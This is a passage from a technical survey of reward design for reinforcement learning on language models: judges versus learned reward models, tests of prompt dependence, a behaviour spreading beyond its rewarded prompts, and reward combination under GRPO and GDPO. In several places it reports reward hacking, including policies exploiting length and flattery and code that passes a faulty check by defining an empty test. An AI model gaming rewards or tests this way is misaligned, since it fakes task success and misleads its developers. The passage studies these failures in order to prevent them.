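A designer can also prompt a judge without a rubric. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for comparing two responses on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, while ignoring their length and order. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes this pairwise scoring from pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades each response separately. GRPO needs a score for every response, and comparing all pairs in a group of eight takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A score based on wins also depends on the other responses in the group, so it isn't a function of x and y alone.

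| | Learned reward model | Judge with a rubric | Judge without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at first, for comparisons and training; low per response | Moderate at first, for writing criteria; rises with each criterion graded | Little preparation; one call per response, or many for pairs |
| Transparency | One unexplained number | A verdict for each criterion | A written explanation, which may not reflect the real reason |
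| Coverage | Whatever influenced the annotators' choices | Only what the criteria mention | Potentially anything, but with unstated priorities |
| Typical exploit | Length, style and text unlike the training data | Partial or implied fulfilment; faults the rubric omits | Flattery, confident tone and length |

Few experiments compare these sources under equal conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting policy with a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Responses became so long that the Arena-Hard score fell from 71.0 to 25.8. Adding a length penalty raised the score to 71.4, still below QUBRIC's 76.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this baseline as unstable in their setup, so the result illustrates how a learned reward can fail but does not measure how well the best learned reward would perform.

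Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks of response comparisons. But *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge with a checklist that trained better policies than specialised reward models did, despite being less accurate on such a benchmark.

For most new tasks without a checkable answer, a prompt-specific rubric with a few general criteria is the better starting point. When a policy begins to exploit the rubric, the designer can see which criterion is responsible and rewrite that criterion. With a learned reward model, the designer usually has to collect more comparisons and retrain the model. A learned reward is still useful when people can recognise quality but can't explain it, as with humour or prose style, or when there are so many responses that calling a judge repeatedly is too expensive. A judge without a rubric is most useful as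 an independent check, since it can detect faults that a rubric omits.

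## Testing whether the reward depends on the prompt

A learned reward model receives the prompt, but its scores may barely depend on it. Suppose the training data contain the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" with "408" as the chosen response and "425" as the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, so the reward model can lower the loss by scoring "408" above "425" whatever the prompt is. It would have to use the prompt only if the data also contained "What is 17 × 25?" with the same two responses and the opposite choice.

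Real datasets rarely contain the same response under two different prompts, because there are so many possible responses. Features of the response alone, such as its length, often predict annotators' choices well enough that a reward model can lower its loss without using the prompt. This weakness matters during reinforcement learning, when the policy generates responses that were not paired with the given prompt in the reward model's training data.

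### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this weakness in QRM-Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets, replaced each pair's prompt with other prompts from the same dataset, and recalculated the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

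A newer experiment seems to show the opposite, that the reward does depend on the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each response under its own prompt and four random ones. Across seven reward models, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Both results can be true because a wrong prompt can lower every response's score by the same amount. If "408" falls from 3 to −1 and "425" falls from 1 to −3, the gap between them is still 2. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shared drop, so only the gap affects reinforcement learning. A reward model can therefore pass a test based only on raw scores even if it would train the same preference under every prompt.

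The shared part of the score does matter for comparing responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's mean score lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

To measure how much of a preference comes from the responses alone, Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

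r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

The reward has a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both the prompt and the response. The difference in reward between two responses splits the same way, into a prompt-free gap that is the same for every prompt and a prompt-related gap that varies with the prompt.

Averaging each response's score over many prompts would be a poor way to find the prompt-free part. Mao and colleagues give an example in which one response scores a million for one prompt in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while another scores 0 for that prompt and 1 for the rest. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, although the second response is better for 999 prompts out of 1,000. They average preference probabilities instead, and define the prompt-free gap Δ_free as the number for which

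average over prompts of σ( Δr(x) − Δ_free ) = 1/2

where Δr(x) is the full gap under prompt x and σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability. Once Δ_free has been subtracted, neither response has an advantage on average.

The left-hand side falls steadily as Δ_free rises, so a program can find the answer by binary search. Suppose the gap between "408" and "425" is +3 for 17 × 24 and +1 for 17 × 25, the two prompts count equally, and the search starts with the range from −4 to 4. The midpoint, 0, gives an average of 0.84, which is too high, so the program keeps the upper half of the range and tries 2. This gives an average of (σ(1) + σ(−1))/2 = 0.5, so the prompt-free gap is 2. The prompt-related gap is +1 for 17 × 24 and −1 for 17 × 25. Both prompts move the preference in the right direction, but 17 × 25 doesn't move it far enough to overcome the general preference for "408".

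The result depends on the weight given to each prompt. In principle, a prompt's weight should reflect how likely it was to produce both responses. When those probabilities are unknown, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed share of the weight and divide the rest equally among the others. If the original prompt had all the weight, the whole reward gap between the two responses would count as prompt-free.

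### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

An ordinary training update increases the full gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but it may do so by increasing either the part that depends on the prompt or the part that doesn't. Mao and colleagues therefore calculate the prompt-free gap of each sampled pair and update the reward model only on pairs whose prompt-free gap is below a moving threshold. These include pairs with a negative gap, where the chosen response scores lower than the rejected one when the prompt is ignored. Pairs above the threshold return to the dataset and can be tried again a limited number of times.

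Mao and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets. In the first, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better response higher, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% after ordinary training on this dataset and 55.8% with the new method. For the second dataset, they copied half the pairs, added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the preferred response to match. Ordinary training on this mixture gave a score of 46.4% and the new method 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from training without the added pairs.

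On 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the method raised average RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial comparisons to the data, reached 77% and 70%. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 32 responses, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

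These gains are only indirect evidence that the new reward models make better use of the prompt, because neither benchmark swaps prompts. Some of the improvement could come from a weaker preference for long responses. The ten-point gain may also be partly due to a weak baseline, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained in the usual way on 70,000 pairs from the same collection averages 83% on RewardBench.

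A large prompt-free gap is expected for qualities such as toxicity, which hardly depend on the prompt, but it is a warning sign when the better response should depend on the prompt.

### When the response reveals the question

Deleting the question has surprisingly little effect on how accurately reward models select solutions to mathematics problems. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used four reward models to choose among several solutions to each problem. They repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with it replaced by the question from another problem. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a strong Qwen model, and the Llama models chose among eight from a much weaker model.

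| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on final answers | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem is overstated. The last column suggests that the scores do depend on the question. If they didn't, a wrong question would do no more harm than a missing one, but it did more harm for all four reward models. For the Llama models, selecting with a wrong question was worse than not selecting at all.

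A more likely explanation is that a worked solution usually reveals its question. A reader who sees "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408" can check the arithmetic without the prompt. The prompt adds little when the solution restates the question correctly, so deleting the prompt is a weak test for worked solutions and a stronger one for bare answers such as "408".

Whether the reward depends on the prompt is crucial when a response correctly solves the wrong problem. "17 × 25 = 425" is correct arithmetic but the wrong response to "What is 17 × 24?", and a reward model that checks only internal consistency would score it highly. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced the numbers in questions with random ones. This altered the scores more than their other changes to the question did, especially on grade-school problems, while deleting the question altered them least. The result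 is encouraging, but they measured only the size of the change, not whether the scores of correct solutions fell, as they should when the numbers in the question no longer match.

The small differences for the Skywork models should also be interpreted cautiously. Selection with the smaller model improved accuracy by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose by removing the question. With the Llama model trained on final answers, selection improved accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, which is clearer evidence that the question helped.

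### Four responses, each suited to a different prompt

A direct test for prompt dependence keeps the responses the same and changes the prompt so that a different response is best. Zhou and Li (2026) built such a benchmark in *RMGAP*, with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that this response suits better than the other three do. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

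A reward that depends only on the response would rank the four responses identically under all four prompts. It would rank the right response first exactly 25% of the time and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. Its ranking would never change when the prompt is paraphrased, so consistency is only valuable alongside accuracy. The first row of the table follows from this argument, and the other rows are results from Zhou and Li.

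| Reward | Best of four correct | Pairs correct | Same ranking under all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the response | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 49.2% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 49.3% | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to score each one | 34.6% | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 46.8% | 67.8% | 10.1% |

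The best of the 24 reward models and judges that Zhou and Li tested got 49.27% right. Current reward models clearly use the prompt, but they choose the wrong response about half the time when the right choice depends on the prompt. The small trained reward model almost matched the much larger prompted judge, and its rankings were far more stable. Consistency is a limited measure, though, because two models trained with DPO kept the same ranking in 56% and 59% of cases but chose the right response only about 30% of the time.

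RMGAP tests sensitivity to requested style, such as formality or level of detail. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct, so a low score is little evidence about whether a reward model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, and some prompts may express their preference less clearly than a person would. Zhou and Li did not train policies on these rewards, so the effect of training with a low-scoring reward model is unknown.

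### Recovering the prompt from the response

A response often reveals the question it answers, so a program can check how well the question can be recovered from it. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to do this. The decoder takes a numerical representation of the response and predicts the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. They trained it on four responses to each prompt, from different sources. Features shared by those responses are likely to reflect the prompt, while differences in length or tone tend to average out.

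The decoder's squared error, e, is small when the response matches the prompt closely. Lu and colleagues add it to the loss for training the reward model:

L = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected + k · (e_chosen − e_rejected) )

The designer chooses the positive number k. If the chosen response matches the prompt better, the last term is negative and the loss is higher, so training has to widen the gap between the rewards to compensate. In theory, the reward model learns to subtract k times the error from the reward it would otherwise have given.

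To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues rewrote good responses to make them longer or more flattering. The decoder had a lower error on the original in 87.7% of cases. But it distinguished responses people had chosen from those they had rejected with only 48.7% accuracy, no better than chance. The error therefore does not measure overall quality and can only supplement human comparisons.

Adding it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. A 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. A more relevant test compared a lengthened response with an equally polite one that had drifted off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic response higher 50% of the time, and the new one 64% of the time.

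The approach has two inherent weaknesses. First, a response can be on topic but wrong. For example, the wrong answer "17 × 24 = 418" is much easier to match to its prompt than the correct answer "408" alone. Second, a refusal may match a harmful request poorly even when refusing is right. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term for the roughly 7% of training pairs where the chosen response matches much worse than the rejected one, but the larger model's accuracy on safety comparisons still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

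### A prompt-swap test

The experiments above suggest a test that needs only a set of prompts and a few responses to each. Choose two responses that are similar in length and style but suit different prompts, such as "408" and "425". Score both under the original prompt and record the gap. Then score them again after each of these changes:

1. Swap the prompt for an unrelated one. If both responses are now equally irrelevant, the gap should shrink towards zero.
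2. Delete the prompt. The gap should shrink for bare answers, but it may remain for worked solutions that restate the question.
3. Change one decisive detail so that the other response becomes the better one. The gap should change sign.
4. Paraphrase the prompt without changing its meaning. The gap should stay about the same.

The table gives invented scores for two reward models.

| Prompt | Model A: "408" | Model A: "425" | Model A: gap | Model B: "408" | Model B: "425" | Model B: gap |
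|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 × 24?" | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| "Name a river in France." | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| No prompt | 1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| "What is 17 × 25?" | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | −1.9 |
| "Multiply 17 by 24." | 3.1 | 1.1 | +2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 | +1.9 |

The two models are indistinguishable on the original prompt. Model A's gap is 2.0 in every row, so training with it would push the policy towards "408" for 17 × 25 as well. Its scores drop by 4 under the question about France, which could be mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt, but the drop is the same for both responses. Model B behaves as it should. A gap that changed sign under the paraphrase would be a third kind of failure, because it would mean that the wording of the prompt matters more than its meaning.

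Changing a decisive detail is the most informative of the four tests, because the designer knows in advance which response should win. The share of pairs whose gap changes sign correctly summarizes the results well. Unrelated prompts are a much easier test. For most of the reward models in *Poolwise*, a response's score fell less under a prompt for a related task than under a random one, so a test that uses only random prompts will overstate how much the reward depends on the prompt.

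Several practical details can distort the results:

- Some prompts raise the score of every response. To detect this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also scored one fixed, generic reply under each prompt. This matters only for raw scores.
- The input format must match the one used in training. When they removed the marker that ends the text, the penalty for a random prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of five reward models. A formatting mistake can therefore make a good reward model look insensitive to the prompt.
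- The prompt includes system instructions and earlier conversation, so the test should change those too. Keeping only the user's last message moved the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 models.
- Small changes in score can still alter a ranking. Paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores in *Poolwise*, yet the best trained reward model in RMGAP kept the same order of four responses only 58% of the time.

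To test a program that checks answers, the designer has to change the stored reference answer along with the prompt. Similarly, for a judge that sees only a rubric and the response, the designer has to change the rubric along with the prompt. Deleting only the prompt should change the reward little, since the relevant information is in the rubric.

### Behaviour that spreads to other prompts

A reward can depend on the prompt as intended and still change the policy's behaviour on prompts where that change wasn't intended, because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts. Suppose a designer gives a bonus for worked steps only when the prompt asks for them, and otherwise rewards only correctness. This reward passes every test above, but it does not discourage the policy from showing its working for all prompts.

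OpenAI described such a case in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, mostly as a playful metaphor. OpenAI later traced this to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system instructions asked for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem.

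The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI had applied the reward only where the personality was switched on, but a third of the mentions came from conversations where it was off. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

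OpenAI gives two explanations for the spread. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays confined to the prompts on which it was rewarded. Developers may also reuse the model's responses as examples in later training, which reinforces the behaviour. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't establish how much each explanation contributed.

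OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

A later experiment shows that such a habit can spread without any reuse of data. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on responses that mentioned goblins, always with the same system instructions. After training with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model mentioned goblins in 56% of responses under that instruction and 39% under others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 60% and 50%.

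They repeated this with 15 different instructions and four behaviours. Behaviour tended to spread further when the instructions left the model's internal state close to its default state, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. This pattern suggests that a distinctive personality should be relatively safe to train. The goblin case is a reason not to rely on that prediction, although OpenAI's reuse of data may explain the difference.

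Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point when it has no system instructions, but leaves it free to change under the training instruction. Goblin mentions under other instructions fell to 4.5% for Qwen and 6.1% for Llama, while mentions under the training instruction rose slightly.

The same idea worked in reinforcement learning on programming problems with a deliberately faulty check, which a response could pass by defining its own empty test. With ordinary GRPO, about 50% of responses exploited the fault under the training instructions, and 54% did so under instructions that forbade it. With the new penalty, at most 0.2% did so under any of the instructions tested. Accuracy under the training instructions was 44.2% with the new penalty, compared with 45.4% for ordinary GRPO and 38.0% for the starting model. An ordinary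 KL penalty under the training instructions also stopped the exploit, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

A designer who rewards a behaviour under one kind of prompt should also track how often it appears under prompts where the reward doesn't apply. OpenAI's overall count showed that mentions of goblins were becoming more common, but only comparing responses with and without the Nerdy instructions showed that they had spread to prompts without those instructions. If a behaviour is unwanted elsewhere, the training data should include prompts where the reward penalises it, or a KL penalty should cover those prompts.

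## Combining several rewards into one number

Most training runs reward more than one quality. A designer may want the answer to 17 × 24 to be correct, readable by the checking program, short and polite. A policy-gradient update needs a single advantage for each response, so the designer has to combine the separate scores into one number, usually by adding them. Adding is simple but has side effects that are easy to miss.

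### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose a tutoring model should answer correctly, explain clearly and stay polite. Programs check correctness and politeness and return 0 or 1, while a judge scores clarity from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores of four responses under four rules for combining these rewards.

| Response | Correct | Clear | Polite | Weighted sum | Gate | Veto | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
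| "408", clear | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | −0.21 |
| "408", unclear | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | −1.31 |
| "418", clear | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | −3.15 |
| "408", clear but insulting | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | −3.15 |

The weighted sum is correctness plus 0.5 times clarity plus 0.2 times politeness. The weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. The insulting response scores higher than the unclear one because it gains 0.3 from its extra 0.6 of clarity and loses only 0.2 on politeness. A weight of 0.4 on politeness would reverse this order.

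With a gate, a secondary reward counts only if the response has earned the primary one. Here, clarity and politeness count only for correct answers, so the wrong answer "418" gets no reward even if it is well explained. The drawback is that the reward no longer distinguishes between wrong answers.

Some rubrics include a veto, which overrides the whole reward when a response has a serious fault. The vetoed score must be lower than any other score a response can get. If the total can be negative, a veto that sets it to 0 raises the score of a response that would otherwise have scored −2.

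The last rule treats each score as the probability that the response is good in that respect and adds the logarithms of the scores. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the table uses 0.95 for a passed check and 0.05 for a failed one. With this rule, any one bad score pulls the total down sharply.

It also matters which reward is gated on which. Brevity is a refinement, so it makes sense to reward it only in correct answers. But a program usually needs the right format to find an answer and grade it, so gating the format reward on correctness would withhold that reward from a policy that hasn't yet learned the format.

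*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward for writing code in which some parts depend on others. A program earns 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. Each execution check counts only if the program passes the one before. The reward adds up to 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution and up to 0.20 for speed, but speed counts only if the program passes every test. A program that fails a test can therefore earn at most 0.70, while one that passes them all earns at least 1.00. Comparing these limits is useful for any weighted sum because it shows whether secondary rewards can outweigh the primary one.

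### Transforming rewards before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked out the logarithmic rule for reward models trained on comparisons. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a reference response with reward r_ref(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), so the transformed reward is

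u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum of their transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both respects, so addition works like a logical AND.

For example, suppose annotators would prefer response A to the reference response 90% of the time on each of two qualities, and response B 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The raw rewards sum to about 4.4 for each response, so a plain sum treats A and B as equal. The probability of being good on both qualities is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the transformed sum makes the ratio of A's probability to B's about 1.8 times what it was under the reference model.

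The transformation also limits the reward for improving an already good response. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% on one quality multiplies a response's relative probability by 10 with raw rewards and by 1.01 with transformed ones. A reward model can hardly make such fine distinctions reliably, so ignoring them removes an opportunity for reward hacking.

The reference reward matters because a learned reward has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which cancels in an ordinary sum but not inside a logarithm. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on the same prompt. Neither subtracting the reference nor taking the log-sigmoid helped by itself.

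When a small PaLM 2 model was trained to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. That measure suits a method built to do well on both, and the larger reward model may share some errors with those used in training. The experiment used PPO, so it doesn't show how the transformation interacts with group normalisation.

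### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu and colleagues objected in *GDPO* that when GRPO normalises the total reward, a response can get the same advantage for satisfying two requirements as for one. The table shows their example, which has two yes-or-no rewards and a group of two responses and uses the standard deviation with n − 1.

| Response A's rewards | Response B's rewards | Totals | Advantages, totals normalised | Advantages, each reward normalised first |
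|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results, so a response that does well on two rewards gets twice the credit of one that does well on only one. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

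Liu and colleagues support the method by counting the distinct sets of advantages it can produce, which outnumber GRPO's with or without the division. But more distinctions are not necessarily better ones, and one of their examples is wrong. They say GDPO gives non-zero advantages for three responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. Each reward is high exactly where the other is low, so with equal weights the normalised values cancel too, and the advantages are all zero.

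The training results are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The table gives average scores over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
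| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% is surprising because removing the division also distinguishes totals of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The rewards' different ranges may also have contributed, since the correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one. When all four responses in a group are equally correct, the division scales up a difference in format so that it counts as much as a difference in correctness would. Without the division, that difference produces only a small update compared with those from groups whose correctness scores differ. Not dividing is still a reasonable default for a single graded reward, but with several rewards it implicitly gives more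 weight to those with wider ranges.

Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't give the rewards equal influence either. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total's variance. That reward almost entirely determines the standard deviation, and therefore how strongly the other two affect the update.

Normalising each reward separately removes these differences in range, but it also changes what the weights mean. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.75. In a group of eight responses, four are correct and seven have the right format, and the badly formatted one is correct. With a plain weighted sum, that response scores 1, and a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.75. Under GDPO, before the batch step, the correct but badly formatted response gets 1.00 − 0.75 × 2.65 = −0.98, while the wrong but well-formatted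 ones get −1.00 + 0.75 × 0.38 = −0.72. Because format failures are rare in this group, GDPO penalises one more than a wrong answer. The trade-off between correctness and format therefore depends on how common each success is, and it changes during training.

Tests by other groups are mixed:

- Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to caption images with graded rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. Its score for correct and complete captions rose from 43.3 to 52.0 when they normalised each reward separately, and fell to 38.0 when they normalised the total.
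- Hu and colleagues compared average pass rates on four coding benchmarks. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for three model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest, with 7 billion parameters. Their own method, which divides the centred total by a quantity based on the correlations between rewards, did better than both at every size.
- Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, found almost no difference on science questions for two Qwen2.5 models (63.3 for GDPO against 63.2 for a plain sum, and 68.0 against 68.7). However, the formula they give for GDPO normalises the final sum within each group instead of over the batch. For groups of two, that makes winning on one reward and winning on both identical again, so this is a weak test of the original method.

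In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) also normalise each reward separately. They argue that a format reward that saturates early eventually dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. This can happen only while some responses still fail the format check, because a reward that every response earns cancels out within the group.

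Normalising each reward separately therefore seems most useful when the rewards are graded and vary by very different amounts. For two or three yes-or-no rewards, a sum with sensible weights may work about as well. With either method, the designer should specify whether the weights apply before or after normalisation.

### Why changing the weights may change little

If training makes a model's responses shorter but less accurate, the designer will probably reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this approach with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and another 1, multiplied by a weight, for staying within 4,000 tokens. They then repeated the runs with a gate, so that a response earned the length reward only if it was correct. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, followed by the share of responses that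 exceeded the limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of responses exceeded the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

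Without the gate, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses were too long. Liu and colleagues explain that the model satisfies the easier reward first. The length reward is easier because even a policy that isn't capable enough to answer correctly can keep its responses short. In similar runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

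Part of the explanation for GRPO is that group normalisation removes a reward's scale when no other reward varies. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and four of them are short, a length weight of 0.25 pushes the policy towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1, even though the policy may need more room to reason on such problems. GDPO's final normalisation covers the whole batch, so the weight still affects the size of the update for such a group, but only the length reward distinguishes the responses.

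The gate removes this pressure. When every response in a group is wrong, none earns the length reward and the group gives no training signal. Training therefore favours brevity only when at least one response is correct. With a length weight of 1, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy on the AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

All eight runs without a gate ended less accurate on the AIME than the model was before training. The best runs with a gate were 2.3 percentage points above the untrained model, which is less than one problem on a test of 30. Over five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 68.0% before training, 68.8% after GDPO without the gate and 70.4% with it. It is more certain that the gated model kept its accuracy while writing far fewer overlong responses, with an average share of 4.9% instead of 54.2%.

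The weight also had a clearer effect once the gate was in place. Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong AIME responses from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO, most of the change came with the first reduction. A reasonable procedure is to set up the gate first and then make fine adjustments with the weight.

Adding a reward can also reduce performance on an existing one. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues first rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed and, if they passed all of them, for staying within the length limit. They then added a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests, one of four benchmarks. But the pass rate fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points, which eliminated most of GDPO's earlier lead over GRPO.

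### Length rewards in other tasks

An upper limit on length is enough for a reasoning model that writes too much, but a captioning model can also exploit a reward by writing too little. Ye and colleagues reward precision, the share of a caption's statements that are correct, and a caption with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong. Without a length rule, average caption length fell from 131 to 81.

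Ye and colleagues solved this with a two-sided gate, which gives a caption the language-quality reward only if it is between half and twice as long as a reference caption. Average length rose to 203, and the captions did better against those of other models than they had before training. When Ye and colleagues removed the lower limit and raised the upper one to three times the reference length, average length fell back to 80. A penalty that grew steadily as length moved further outside an acceptable range gave an average length of 90. Its captions scored about as well on correctness and completeness, but worse in the comparisons with other models.

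Removing the language-quality reward slightly raised the scores for correctness and usefulness, but captions grew to an average length of 375 and did much worse in the comparisons. Those two scores alone would have made the reward look unnecessary.

Image classification needs a different length target. Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small vision-language model for keeping the length of its written reasoning within a set range, which they raised from 0–20 characters to 60–80. Accuracy at identifying aircraft, cars, flowers and pets fell as the reasoning grew longer. A length reward that works for mathematics may harm performance on other tasks.

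### A documented mixture of judge and rule

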